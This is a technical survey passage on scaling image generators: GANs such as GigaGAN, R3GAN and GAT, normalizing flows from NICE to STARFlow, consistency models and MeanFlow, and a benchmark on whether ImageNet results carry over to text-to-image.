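*Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a GAN could learn from captioned web images, starting with a version of StyleGAN2 that accepted text. Making the network 5.7 times larger worsened the FID from 29.91 to 34.07, even though the training images came from two web collections containing billions of image-text pairs in total. So varied data and a bigger network were not enough by themselves. This counts only partly against the more optimistic reading of the JFT-300M result, because Gwern had already observed that StyleGAN2's heavy regularisation makes it a poor fit for varied images.

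Kang and colleagues then redesigned the network. They let the text determine which filters each layer uses, and added attention based on distances between features, because the usual form often made training collapse. They also trained the discriminator to reject images that did not match their captions, judged the output at several resolutions, and used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, as an extra source of training signals. These changes lowered the FID to 13.67. A larger network with much longer training then brought it to 9.18. The final system, GigaGAN, has a billion parameters, counting those of a second GAN that enlarges the images from 64×64 to 512×512.

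| | GigaGAN | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.0 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Images seen in training | 0.98 billion | 3.16 billion |
| Training compute, in A100 days | 4,783 | 6,250 |
| FID on captioned photographs | 9.09 | 9.62 |
| Time per image | 0.13 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

GigaGAN matched a widely used diffusion model with about three quarters of the training compute, so ImageNet's size was not a hard limit for GANs. But the two systems differ in their training data and text encoders, and CLIP helped to train GigaGAN directly. FID also overstated GigaGAN's quality. GigaGAN's score was better than DALL-E 2's 10.39, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that DALL-E 2's pictures were more realistic and followed the prompt better. In their examples, GigaGAN had trouble with the legs of a bed and the symmetry of a vase.

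The need for so many changes supports Dhariwal and Nichol's claim that GANs are difficult to scale. The timing also fits Gwern's account, because no one made this kind of effort on billions of web images until 2023.

### Simpler training and a rule for the learning rate

Huang and colleagues showed that some of the difficulty came from outdated designs. Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator compares each generated image with a real one, so the generator can no longer succeed by pushing all its images past a single boundary. They also penalise the discriminator when small changes to a real or generated image sharply change its output.

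They tested the relativistic loss on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 distinct combinations of digits. With a penalty on real images alone, training diverged under both the classic and the relativistic loss. With penalties on both real and generated images, the classic GAN produced 693 of the combinations and the relativistic one produced all 1,000. They had proved that the relativistic loss with either penalty converges if training starts close enough to the solution. But the real-image penalty alone failed in practice because an untrained network starts far from the solution.

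Huang and colleagues stripped StyleGAN2 of its many special techniques, which raised its FID on photographs of faces from 7.52 to 12.46 in short training runs. The new loss lowered the FID only to 11.65, but a modern network design then lowered it to 7.05. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. This weakens Goodfellow's explanation a little, since a GAN can evidently do without most of the tricks that made it complicated. However, the face generator had only about 25 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

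Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, looked at scaling itself. Their model, GAT, adopts two features of modern diffusion systems by working in the latent space of a VAE and using Transformers for both networks. They trained four sizes on ImageNet at 256×256, and the larger models consistently had better FIDs. Across these experiments,

FID ≈ 352,000 · C^(−0.456),

where C is the total training compute in billions of FLOPs. By this formula, halving the FID takes about 4.6 times as much compute. This is the kind of scaling evidence that Gwern had found missing.

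The largest GAT, with 602 million parameters, reached an FID of 2.18 in one step after 60 epochs (passes through the training data). MeanFlow, the best non-GAN one-step model in the comparison, reached 3.43 after 240 epochs (see "Consistency models and MeanFlow: one-step generation from CIFAR-10 upwards"). GAT also had higher recall, 0.572 compared with 0.525, so its better FID did not come at the expense of variety. The difference in epochs overstates GAT's efficiency, because each GAN epoch trains two networks. GAT's discriminator also learns from the features of DINOv2, a pretrained image-understanding network, which improved the results substantially.

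The larger models did not train well with the small model's settings. When Hyun and colleagues trained the second-smallest GAT with the learning rate of the smallest, it diverged. With the rates swapped the other way, the smallest learned too slowly. Their remedy is to lower the learning rate in proportion to the width:

η = η_base · C_base / C_model,

where C_base and C_model are the numbers of channels in the tuned model and the new one. A layer's output is a weighted sum over its channels. If a training step changes every weight by a similar amount, twice as many channels can produce twice as large a change in the output. Halving the learning rate cancels this, so neither network changes faster than the other can follow.

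Another problem appeared in larger models, where the generator's early layers contributed little to the image. To address this, Hyun and colleagues had these layers produce rough images, which the discriminator compared with heavily noised real images.

According to Hyun and colleagues, DiT, a diffusion Transformer, scales with the same settings at every size. A GAN's greater sensitivity is what one would expect from Goodfellow's explanation, and it supports the complaint that GANs need carefully chosen settings. But a one-line rule set the learning rate for all four sizes, so the difficulty was fairly easy to overcome. A researcher who started from a small experiment and only enlarged the network would have wrongly concluded that GAT doesn't scale.

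### The missing comparison at a billion images

Results on ImageNet can't do much more to settle the dispute. GAT's formula implies that only about 1.6 times more compute would lower FID from 2.18 to 1.78, the score Tian and colleagues reported for real validation photographs. Researchers also disagree about how good the best GANs are. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) rates StyleGAN-XL, which has a quarter of DiT's parameters, as comparable to DiT. Kang and colleagues thought StyleGAN-XL's images looked worse than those of an older diffusion model, even though StyleGAN-XL had the better FID.

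The evidence on how text-to-image diffusion scales has improved a great deal since Gwern's essay. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs and found that they scale as predictably as language models. No comparable study of text-to-image GANs seems to exist. GAT's formula covers only ImageNet, where it gives an FID of 2.18 at roughly 3×10²⁰ FLOPs.

Adversarial training remains in wide use, including inside the tokenizers of many diffusion systems (see "VQ-VAE: compressing images before generating them"). As complete image generators, GANs have kept improving with scale once researchers adapted them, but no one knows how they rank against diffusion on very large datasets. No one has compared the two at equal compute on the same billion or more captioned images, with the same text encoder and similar care in tuning the settings. GigaGAN is the closest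 attempt so far, but Kang and colleagues relied on published figures for most of its rivals because retraining them would have cost too much.

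## Normalizing flows: passed over, then scaled up in 2025

Normalizing flows had never led in image quality and received little attention for several years. In 2024 and 2025, a group at Apple revived them with a different network design, and its largest flow comes close to some established diffusion models.

### Exact probabilities from an invertible function

A flow's invertible function f maps an image x to noise z = f(x). The noise follows a known distribution p₀, usually a standard bell curve, so the density of any image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

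p(x) = p₀(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second factor measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. In one dimension, it is the slope of f. Suppose an "image" is a single number and f(x) = (x − 3)/2. The image x = 5 becomes z = 1, where the standard bell curve has a height of 0.242. The slope is 1/2, so the density of the image is 0.242 × 1/2 = 0.121.

Training raises the density that the network assigns to real images. Multiplying by the slope prevents the network from doing this just by squeezing every image towards zero. With a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same image would land at z = 0.2, where the bell curve is higher, at 0.391, but its density would fall to 0.039.

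Invertibility severely restricts the design of a flow. No layer may discard information, because if two images became the same noise, they could not both be recovered. The number of values must also stay the same throughout, so a 256×256 colour image needs 196,608 values of noise, whereas a GAN can start from far fewer random numbers. The determinant can also take a lot of computation. For a 32×32 colour image, ∂f/∂x is a 3,072 × 3,072 table of slopes, and the work of computing a general determinant grows roughly with the cube of the table's width.

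### Coupling layers, 2014 to 2018

Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, made both the inverse and the determinant easy to compute with a coupling layer. It splits the values into two halves, leaves the first unchanged, and shifts the second by an amount that a network m computes from the first:

y_a = x_a, y_b = x_b + m(x_a).

If x is (2, 5) and m turns 2 into 3, the output is (2, 8). To go back, the program reads the unchanged 2, computes the 3 again and subtracts it. Because the program never has to invert m, m can be any network. The table of slopes is triangular, with zeros on one side of the diagonal, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. The next layer swaps the halves.

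NICE used four such layers and a final rescaling. Its creators tested it on MNIST, faces, photographed house numbers and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, its log likelihood of 5,372 nats beat the 3,622 of the best earlier model they knew of. NICE's result is about 4.48 bits per dimension, the usual unit.

*Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) added multiplication, so that y_b = x_b · exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a), where s and t are networks. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) replaced the fixed reshuffling of channels between layers with a learned, invertible mixing. In a test on CIFAR-10, this improved the likelihood and increased training time by about 7%. Flow++ (2019) added attention and a more elaborate coupling layer.

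| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 32×32 | ImageNet 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE (2014) | 4.48 | – | – |
| Real NVP (2016) | 3.49 | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow (2018) | 3.35 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| Flow++ (2019) | – | – | 3.69 |
| PixelRNN (2016), for comparison | 3.00 | 3.86 | 3.63 |

Flows' scores, in bits per dimension, improved steadily but remained worse than a 2016 pixel model's. Flows were attractive instead because they could produce all the pixels in parallel. Glow generated a 256×256 face in about 0.13 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

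Training was much less convenient. For those faces, Kingma and Dhariwal stacked 192 flow steps, and memory limits allowed only one image per processor, which implies 40 processors for their batches of 40 images. They did not publish the training time, but *Wavelet Flow* (2020) estimates it at 6,700 GPU-hours, or about 280 days on one GPU, for a dataset of 30,000 faces. It estimates 3,700 GPU-hours for bedrooms at only 64×64 pixels. The faces looked realistic, though Kingma and Dhariwal had reduced the colours to 32 levels per channel and drawn the noise from a narrower range to avoid noisy pictures.

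Dinh and colleagues noticed in 2016 that Real NVP improved with more parameters, and concluded that "larger models are likely to further improve performance". Van den Oord and colleagues made almost the same prediction for PixelCNN. But few people built much larger flows. Shirvani points out that flows can need a lot of computation at high resolutions, because they must be invertible and require computing determinants, and that this can limit their large-scale use compared with GANs and diffusion models. By 2024, the Apple group could not find any published FID for a flow on ImageNet, and suspected that nobody had good enough results to report.

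### TarFlow: many patches instead of two halves

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, asked whether flows were limited in principle or had merely lacked a good architecture. Their model, TarFlow, cuts the image into patches and transforms each one using all the patches before it:

z_i = (x_i − μ(x_<i)) · exp(−α(x_<i)).

A Transformer computes the shift μ and the scale α. The inverse step multiplies z_i by exp(α) and adds μ. The Jacobian is again triangular, and its log-determinant is minus the sum of all the α values. A coupling layer can be seen as the two-patch case, with the first patch left unchanged.

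TarFlow stacks several of these blocks, usually eight, and reverses the order of the patches from one block to the next. The stacking is essential because in a single block, each patch follows one bell curve once the earlier patches are known. If the next patch could be either dark hair or pale sky, that curve has to cover both and everything in between. With one block the FID was 267, no better than random guessing, but two blocks worked reasonably well.

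On ImageNet at 64×64, TarFlow scored 2.99 bits per dimension. The best earlier score in the team's comparison was 3.20, from a diffusion-type model, and Glow scored 3.81. To get TarFlow's score, the team followed the traditional practice in likelihood experiments with flows and added uniform noise about one level wide to make the whole-number colour values continuous. But models trained this way had constant numerical problems during generation and could not produce sensible pictures.

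Three additions made generation work:

- The team trained on images with stronger, bell-curve noise, which typically shifts a colour value by about 6 levels out of 255. The inverse function then learns from a spread-out region around each image instead of isolated points.
- A model trained on noisy images generates noisy images, so the program cleans each result y with x = y + σ² ∇ log p(y), where σ is the noise level. The gradient is the score that Song and Ermon had trained a network to estimate. A flow can compute it from its own density, without a second network.
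- The team adapted classifier-free guidance by exaggerating the effect of the label on μ and α.

With these additions, TarFlow reached an FID of 2.66 on ImageNet at 64×64, ahead of BigGAN's 4.06 but behind the 1.55 of a leading diffusion model. At 128×128 it scored 5.03, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model. The noise level that suited 64×64 also did not carry over to 128×128, where three times as much noise worked better.

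### STARFlow and text-to-image generation

The same group scaled the method up in *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), with a 1.4-billion-parameter model for ImageNet and a 3.8-billion-parameter text-to-image model. The team included Laurent Dinh, the first author of both *NICE* and the Real NVP paper.

The STARFlow paper found that guidance in TarFlow affected the image only through the first few blocks after the noise, which suggested that those blocks did most of the useful computation. STARFlow therefore has one deep block, with 18 or 24 layers, followed by five shallow blocks with two layers each. At 256×256, this design lowered the FID from 5.56 to 4.69 with a similar number of parameters. Moving from pixels to the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder lowered it further, to 2.40 (see "VQ-VAE: compressing images before generating them").

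Text-to-image generation also exposed a weakness in TarFlow's guidance. On ImageNet, the old method worked near its best setting, but it became unstable at the strong guidance that detailed prompts need. Gu and colleagues derived a replacement from the probability distributions with and without the label. If s is the ratio of their variances and ω the strength of guidance, the new mean is

μ_c + ωs / (1 + ω − ωs) · (μ_c − μ_u),

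where μ_c is the mean with the label and μ_u the mean without it. When the variances are equal, this is ordinary guidance. But with ω = 4 and s = 1.25, the denominator is zero, so the team limits s to at most 1. They also had to limit the scales inside the network, because the loss rewards it for making some of them arbitrarily small.

The text-to-image model trained on about 700 million image-text pairs, using 64 H100 processors for around two weeks. These are STARFlow's scores beside those of diffusion models, with parameter counts where Gu and colleagues list them:

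| Test | STARFlow | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 256×256, FID | 2.40 (1.4 billion) | DiT 2.27 (675 million); SiT 2.06 (675 million) |
| ImageNet 512×512, FID | 3.00 (1.4 billion) | DiT 3.04 (674 million); EDM2-XXL 1.25 (1.5 billion) |
| Captioned photographs, FID | 9.1 (3.8 billion) | DALL-E 2 10.4 (5.5 billion); Imagen 7.3 (3 billion) |
| GenEval, higher is better | 0.56 | SDXL 0.55; Stable Diffusion 3 0.74 |

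GenEval checks whether a picture contains the objects, numbers, colours and positions in the prompt. STARFlow's overall score is level with SDXL's, but on prompts with two objects it scored 0.58, compared with SDXL's 0.74. It is fair to call STARFlow nearly as good as diffusion models from 2022 and 2023, but it was well behind EDM2-XXL and Stable Diffusion 3, both from 2024.

Gu and colleagues also trained a diffusion Transformer and a discrete autoregressive model with architectures close to STARFlow's. STARFlow had the best FID at every checkpoint when they computed it from 50,000 samples. This comparison is better evidence than a table of published scores, but they trained the 2.1-billion-parameter diffusion model with the settings in DiT's official code, which DiT's developers had chosen for smaller models. The published DiT, with a third of that model's parameters, has a better FID than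 STARFlow.

The FID of 2.40 may be partly due to the decoder. When the team added the usual noise to the latents of real photographs and decoded them, the FID was 2.73, so a better flow might not have improved the score much.

### Slow sampling, video and the work of 2026

TarFlow and STARFlow lack Glow's fast sampling because, like PixelCNN, they generate one position at a time, and they repeat this for every block. For a 256×256 image, STARFlow has 1,024 latent positions and six blocks, so sampling takes about 6,000 consecutive steps, most of which run through only two layers. A 1024×1024 image has 16,384 positions.

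Gu and colleagues report that STARFlow takes 35 seconds to generate a batch of 16 images at 256×256, or about 2.2 seconds per image, compared with 72 seconds for TarFlow's equal-sized blocks. However, the times they list for STARFlow's individual blocks add up to only 28 seconds. They call STARFlow's sampling "still relatively slow". STARFlow was faster than their diffusion model, but that model used 250 steps, five times as many as Leng and colleagues use by default.

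The approach has since spread to other kinds of data. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) cites STARFlow-V, an end-to-end video model from 2025, and STARFlow2, which combines a flow with a language model to handle several kinds of data. Dinh and Kingma had both worked on an earlier video flow, VideoFlow, by 2020.

Other work in 2026 brought flows closer to diffusion. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu et al., 2026) adds several denoising steps after the autoregressive generation, which increases the computation in an already slow process. It reports competitive results on ImageNet from 64×64 to 256×256, along with characteristic artifacts. *The Coupling Within* (2026) applies a trained flow to flow matching, which ordinarily pairs images with noise at random. The flow supplies these pairs instead, because it assigns each image its own point in the noise.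 A second model trained on perfect pairs of this kind would in theory need only one step to generate an image.

### A failed architecture or a failed principle

*The Coupling Within* notes that flows had a reputation for scaling badly to large, complex datasets. But the best-known experiments of 2014–2018 all used coupling layers. An autoregressive flow much like TarFlow, without the Transformer, existed by 2017. Kingma and Dhariwal reasonably left it out of their comparisons because it could not generate pixels in parallel. As a result, the best-known experiments provided little evidence about autoregressive flows, the kind that later scaled.

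Zhai and colleagues tested the architecture more directly. They trained three versions on ImageNet at 64×64 with similar training costs and the same noise and denoising. One version replaced the patch-by-patch order with coupling between channels, and another could shift values but not rescale them, much like the layers in NICE. These are the FIDs:

| | TarFlow | Channel coupling | No rescaling |
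|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 25.3 | 50.3 | 81.5 |
| With guidance | 5.7 | 20.4 | 51.0 |

With equal compute, the architecture made a large difference (see "What separated the successes, and what a list of successes can prove"), but it was not the whole explanation. Channel coupling with guidance beat TarFlow without guidance, so the flows of 2018 were also limited by the lack of techniques that nobody had invented yet. A coupling-layer flow with billions of parameters and all the modern additions might still do well.

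The failure of TarFlow's single-block version suggests that the flow contributed to TarFlow's success, and that autoregressive Transformers alone don't explain it. The single-block version is an ordinary autoregressive model with a bell curve for each patch, and it needed further invertible blocks to work.

Exact likelihood survived only in part. TarFlow's image generators learn the density of noisy images, not clean ones. STARFlow computes exact densities only for its noisy latents, and its training objective for the images is a bound on their likelihood, as in a VAE. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026) applies both designs to molecules but leaves out the autoencoder, because its sampling method depends on exact probabilities, which a latent space would rule out. The flows that scaled to text-to-image generation still train an invertible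 function by maximum likelihood, but they lack the fast sampling and exact image probabilities that had made flows attractive.

The poor early record therefore did not show that flows would fail at scale. A reader in 2018 could fairly have concluded that Glow took a lot of compute to train and was behind other models on likelihood, but had no evidence about larger autoregressive flows. STARFlow's loss and FID improved as its developers made the main block deeper, though the developers did not fit a scaling law that could be used to predict how it would compare with diffusion.

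Scaling up did not make flows as widely used as diffusion. *One Layer Is Enough* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple and with Gu as a co-author, presents a latent space that works with both STARFlow and diffusion models. Yet the paper describes diffusion as "the dominant framework" for high-resolution images and video, and its lead ImageNet result, an FID of 1.29, comes from a diffusion model.

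## Consistency models and MeanFlow: one-step generation from CIFAR-10 upwards

Diffusion models usually make dozens or hundreds of passes to generate an image (see "Diffusion models: from toy experiments in 2015 to the standard method"). By 2023, a one-step generator had achieved an excellent score on CIFAR-10. The same method did very badly in a later test on ImageNet at 256×256, and one-step models of this kind worked well at that size only after researchers changed how they trained them.

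### One endpoint for every path

A diffusion sampler can leave out the fresh noise that the 2020 version adds at each step, and follow a fixed path, the probability flow, from pure noise to an image:

dx/dσ = −σ ∇ log p_σ(x),

where σ is the noise level and p_σ is the distribution of images with that much noise. Each starting noise then leads to exactly one image. But the paths usually curve, so a program that takes only a few long steps ends up in the wrong place.

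Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, trained a network f to jump straight to the end of the path. Two points on the same path have the same endpoint, so the network should give the same output for both:

f(x_σ, σ) = f(x_σ′, σ′).

This is the consistency condition. A network that always produced a grey square would also satisfy it, so the design forces f to return its input unchanged at the lowest noise level.

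To train from scratch, the program adds the same noise z to an image x at two neighbouring levels and minimises

L = E[λ(σ_i) · d(f_θ(x + σ_{i+1} z, σ_{i+1}), f_θ⁻(x + σ_i z, σ_i))],

where d is a distance between the two outputs and λ a weight. The output for the noisier image has to match the output for the cleaner one, which training treats as a constant (the minus sign in θ⁻ marks this). The two points do not lie on exactly the same path, because many images could have produced the noisier one. This error disappears only as the levels get infinitely close together.

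The other option is distillation, in which an already trained diffusion model computes the step from the noisier point to the cleaner one. Distillation worked much better at first. With one sampling step, the distilled model had an FID of 3.55 on CIFAR-10 and 6.20 on ImageNet at 64×64, compared with 8.70 and 13.0 for the model trained from scratch.

### A strong score on CIFAR-10

Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, overtook distillation with a method they named iCT, which trains from scratch. The original version had computed the cleaner image's output with a running average of the network's past parameters. Using a dataset with a single point, they proved that this can leave the objective with no information about the data, so they switched to the current parameters. They also replaced the distance d, which had relied on features from another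 trained network, with

d(a, b) = √(‖a − b‖² + c²) − c,

which penalises large errors less than squared error does. Finally, they doubled the number of noise intervals repeatedly during training, from 10 to 1,280. Having few intervals makes the target inaccurate, while having many makes the training signal noisier.

iCT reached a one-step FID of 2.83 on CIFAR-10, and 2.51 with a network twice as deep. Ho and colleagues' diffusion model had needed 1,000 steps for 3.17. Song and Dhariwal did most of their tuning on CIFAR-10, but the changes also helped on ImageNet at 64×64, where the two versions scored 4.02 and 3.25. A reader in 2023 therefore had good results on two datasets and little reason to expect trouble on a third.

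### 34.24 on ImageNet at 256×256

The trouble shows up in a comparison with two methods from 2025, Inductive Moment Matching and MeanFlow. These are their one-step FIDs:

| Method, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 256×256 |
|---|---|---|
| iCT | 2.83 | 34.24 |
| MeanFlow | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Inductive Moment Matching | 3.20 | 7.77 |

iCT has the best score on CIFAR-10 but by far the worst on ImageNet, at 34.24. However, *Inductive Moment Matching* (Zhou, Ermon and Song, 2025), which reports the ImageNet score, presents a rival method, and iCT's inventors might have tuned it better. The networks also differed. The CIFAR-10 models were U-Nets with about 55 million parameters that worked on pixels, while the ImageNet models had about 675 million and worked in a latent space.

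Guidance probably also accounts for part of the gap. The two newer methods used it on ImageNet, but Lu and Song (2024), in *Simplifying, Stabilizing and Scaling Continuous-Time Consistency Models*, describe it as incompatible with training a consistency model from scratch. DiT, a diffusion model of the same size, has an FID of 9.62 without guidance, which is a fairer comparison for iCT than the guided scores in the table. Even compared with that score, iCT's FID was about 3.6 times as high, whereas on CIFAR-10 it was within 40% of a leading diffusion model's 2.04.

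### Moving targets and discretisation error

A consistency model learns from its own predictions, so its target changes whenever the network does. *Duality Models* (2026) identifies this "moving target" as a common cause of unstable training. Mistakes can also spread, because the output at each noise level serves as the target for the next level up.

Discretisation error comes from comparing points that are a finite distance apart, and using more intervals reduces it. But when Lu and Song distilled a model on ImageNet at 512×512, adding intervals improved the images only up to about 1,000 intervals. Beyond that, limited numerical precision made the images worse.

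Zhou and colleagues propose another cause. A consistency loss compares one output with one target, so nothing pushes different outputs apart. Their method compares small groups of outputs, drawing each output towards the target group and away from the others in its own group. With groups of one, it reduces to a consistency model. On ImageNet at 256×256, training collapsed with groups of one or two but worked well with groups of four. This is the most direct evidence about what goes wrong at this resolution, though the team used their own settings rather than iCT's.

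### Continuous time and 1.5 billion parameters

Lu and Song eliminated discretisation error by shrinking the gap between the two points to zero. Training then depends on the tangent df/dt, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along its path. For a perfect consistency model, the tangent is zero. The gradient for training is

∇_θ E[w(t) · f_θ(x_t, t)ᵀ · df_θ⁻(x_t, t)/dt],

where w(t) is a weight.

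Earlier attempts at this had been extremely unstable. Lu and Song traced the problem to how the network receives the time t. The usual design feeds in a logarithm of the noise level, which makes one term of the tangent grow without limit as the image approaches pure noise. They instead fed in t directly, encoded it more smoothly, and divided each tangent by its length plus 0.1. The division shrinks a tangent of length 100 to just under 1 and lengthens one of length 0.1 to 0.5, so a few extreme examples can no longer dominate training.

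Large models needed more engineering. Some values overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the researchers rearranged the calculation. Flash Attention, a standard way to save memory in Transformers, could not compute the required derivative, so they wrote a version that could. With these changes they trained consistency models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, both from scratch and by distillation. These are the one-step FIDs, with the diffusion models that served as teachers for distillation:

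| Dataset | From scratch | Distilled | Teacher (number of steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.85 | 3.66 | 2.01 (35) |
| ImageNet 64×64 | 2.04 | 2.44 | 1.33 (63) |
| ImageNet 512×512, 1.5 billion parameters | 4.29 | 2.28 | 1.73 (63) |

Training from scratch gave better results than distillation on both small datasets but clearly worse results on the large one. Lu and Song attribute this to greater variance in training from scratch at large scale. Guidance may again have contributed, since the distilled model at 512×512 learned from a guided teacher. Whatever the cause, someone who chose between the two approaches based on CIFAR-10 would have chosen the worse one for 512×512.

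Distillation was also more predictable than training from scratch. At 512×512, the one-step student's FID was between 32% and 38% higher than its teacher's at all five model sizes, from 280 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so anyone who knows how the diffusion model scales can estimate its student's FID fairly well. With two steps, the largest student reached 1.88, within 9% of its teacher. The models trained from scratch improved from 10.13 to 4.33 as they grew to 1.1 billion parameters, then only to 4.29 at 1.5 billion. But the predictability of distillation comes largely from diffusion, and distillation requires training a diffusion model first.

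### MeanFlow and average velocity

Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, started from flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocity v at one moment on the path. MeanFlow learns the average velocity between two times r and t:

u(z_t, r, t) = 1/(t − r) · ∫_r^t v(z_τ, τ) dτ,

where z_t is the noisy image at time t. Suppose a single colour value moves at velocity 2τ. Between time 0 and time 1, it travels a distance of 1, so its average velocity is 1. A program that knew only the velocity at time 1, which is 2, and took one step back would go twice as far as it should.

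Calculating the integral for every training example would take too much computation. Geng and colleagues avoid it by multiplying both sides by t − r and differentiating with respect to t, which gives

u = v − (t − r) · du/dt.

In the example, the average velocity from 0 to t is t, which rises at a rate of 1. At t = 1, the formula gives 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, the correct average. The training objective is

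L = E‖u_θ(z_t, r, t) − sg(v_t − (t − r) · du_θ/dt)‖²,

where v_t is the noise minus the clean image and sg again marks a constant. To generate an image, the program draws noise ε and computes ε − u_θ(ε, 0, 1) in a single pass.

A consistency model always jumps to the end of the path, whereas MeanFlow learns jumps between any two points. When r = t, the correction vanishes and the objective becomes ordinary flow matching, which gives the network a target that does not depend on its own predictions. In a test with a small model, setting r = t for 75% of the training examples worked best, with a one-step FID of 61. Setting r = t for all of them, which is plain flow matching, gave an FID of 329. Geng and colleagues argue that MeanFlow is more stable because its target follows from a definition rather than a rule imposed on the network. This is only partly convincing, because the target still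 contains du_θ/dt, which changes as the network learns.

The team also built guidance into the training target, so it needs no extra pass during generation. In the small model, this lowered the FID from 61 to 15.5. With guidance, larger models did steadily better:

| Parameters | One-step FID, ImageNet 256×256 |
|---|---|
| 131 million | 6.17 |
| 308 million | 5.01 |
| 459 million | 3.84 |
| 676 million | 3.43 |

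With two passes and longer training, the largest MeanFlow model reached 2.20, slightly better than the 2.27 that DiT reached with 500 passes, including those for guidance. All the MeanFlow models were trained from scratch, without a teacher or a schedule of noise intervals. A GAN has since done better in one step than MeanFlow's 3.43 (see "GANs: leading results until 2021, and the dispute over why they were dropped"). *RepFlow* (2026) lists Improved MeanFlow, Pixel MeanFlow and Drifting Models as newer work that applies such ideas to larger models.

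### From class labels to text

ImageNet has only 1,000 labels, which a network can easily tell apart, whereas captions can differ by a single word that changes the picture. In *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt MeanFlow to captions by fine-tuning SANA-1.5, an existing text-to-image model, but failed. The model still worked well with 20 steps, scoring 0.83 on GenEval, but its score was only 0.50 with four. Retraining the text encoder (the part that turns the prompt into numbers) on different data did not solve the problem.

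The same approach worked on BLIP3o-NEXT, a model with a similar image generator but a different text encoder:

| Steps | GenEval before MeanFlow training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.91 | – |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the text encoder was the obstacle. An ordinary diffusion model can correct an early misreading of the prompt in later steps. A one-step model cannot, so its encoder has to represent similar prompts in clearly different ways. The team tested this by using each encoder to find captions similar to a given one and measuring how much the matching photographs resembled each other. BLIP3o-NEXT's encoder scored 0.734 and SANA-1.5's scored 0.713.

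That is a small difference to explain a success and a failure, and the two models differ in other ways, including their earlier training. An encoder did well on the team's other test if its output barely changed when part of the prompt was missing, so an encoder that gave nearly the same output for every prompt would also do well. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require training the same image generator with each encoder.

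The one-step model also did worse on the harder parts of GenEval. It scored 0.47 for giving the right colours to the right objects, while the original model scored 0.79 with 30 steps. Zhao and colleagues started from a trained model with 3 billion parameters, so their result does not show that MeanFlow can learn text-to-image generation from scratch.

Researchers had already applied distilled consistency models to this task. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, SANA-Sprint (0.6 billion parameters) scores 0.77 in four steps, and rCM (14 billion) scores 0.83. Both use continuous-time consistency distillation, which had performed worse than training from scratch on CIFAR-10.

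### Repairs that CIFAR-10 did not call for

iCT's score on CIFAR-10 was good evidence that one-step generation without a discriminator was feasible, and MeanFlow later confirmed this at 256×256. But the score gave no hint that iCT itself would do so badly there.

One of the later problems had already appeared on CIFAR-10. Song and Dhariwal saw continuous-time training diverge there when the network was too sensitive to small changes in the noise level, and they fixed it with a smoother encoding. The same fix only slightly improved the FID of iCT, which used discrete steps, so it would have been easy to treat as a minor refinement. Other fixes addressed conditions absent from the CIFAR-10 tests, such as memory-saving attention in large Transformers and natural-language prompts.

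CIFAR-10 was more useful for rejecting bad designs than for choosing the best one. Zhou and colleagues tried five combinations of noise schedule and network output on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 256×256. The same two combinations came last on both datasets, with FIDs above 3.4 on CIFAR-10 and above 46 on ImageNet. The best combination on CIFAR-10, with an FID of 2.10, came third on ImageNet with 28.67. One that did better on ImageNet, with 27.01, had scored 2.53 on CIFAR-10.

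## Controlled tests of whether ImageNet gains carry over to text-to-image

When a method does well in a small test but badly in a later, larger one, the cause is often unclear because other things have usually changed too, as they had for iCT on ImageNet. A controlled test removes much of this uncertainty because one team trains the same methods on both tasks with the same code. The team also publishes the scores of the methods that do badly, whereas a history of large systems mostly covers the ones that did well.

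### DiffusionBench: 21 models on two tasks

In June 2026, Leng and colleagues published a controlled test of whether ImageNet gains carry over to text-to-image, using 21 latent diffusion models. In their code, changing about 12 lines of configuration switches a diffusion Transformer from ImageNet to text-to-image. On ImageNet, the network receives eight tokens that represent the category, while for text-to-image it receives 256 tokens that a small language model computes from the prompt. Nearly everything else stays the same, including the image size, the network design and the 100,000 training steps. Before the comparison, the team retrained six published methods and matched or beat the FIDs originally reported for them.

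They scored the text-to-image models with GenEval and two other tests. DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts, and GenAIBench relies on a model that judges how well a picture fits its prompt. The last column below counts how often the model with the better ImageNet FID also had the better text-to-image score, among the 210 possible pairs of models:

| Text-to-image score | Correlation with ImageNet FID | Variance shared | Pairs in the same order |
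|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | −0.56 | 31% | 152 |
| DPG-Bench | −0.58 | 34% | 153 |
| GenAIBench | −0.38 | 14% | 126 |

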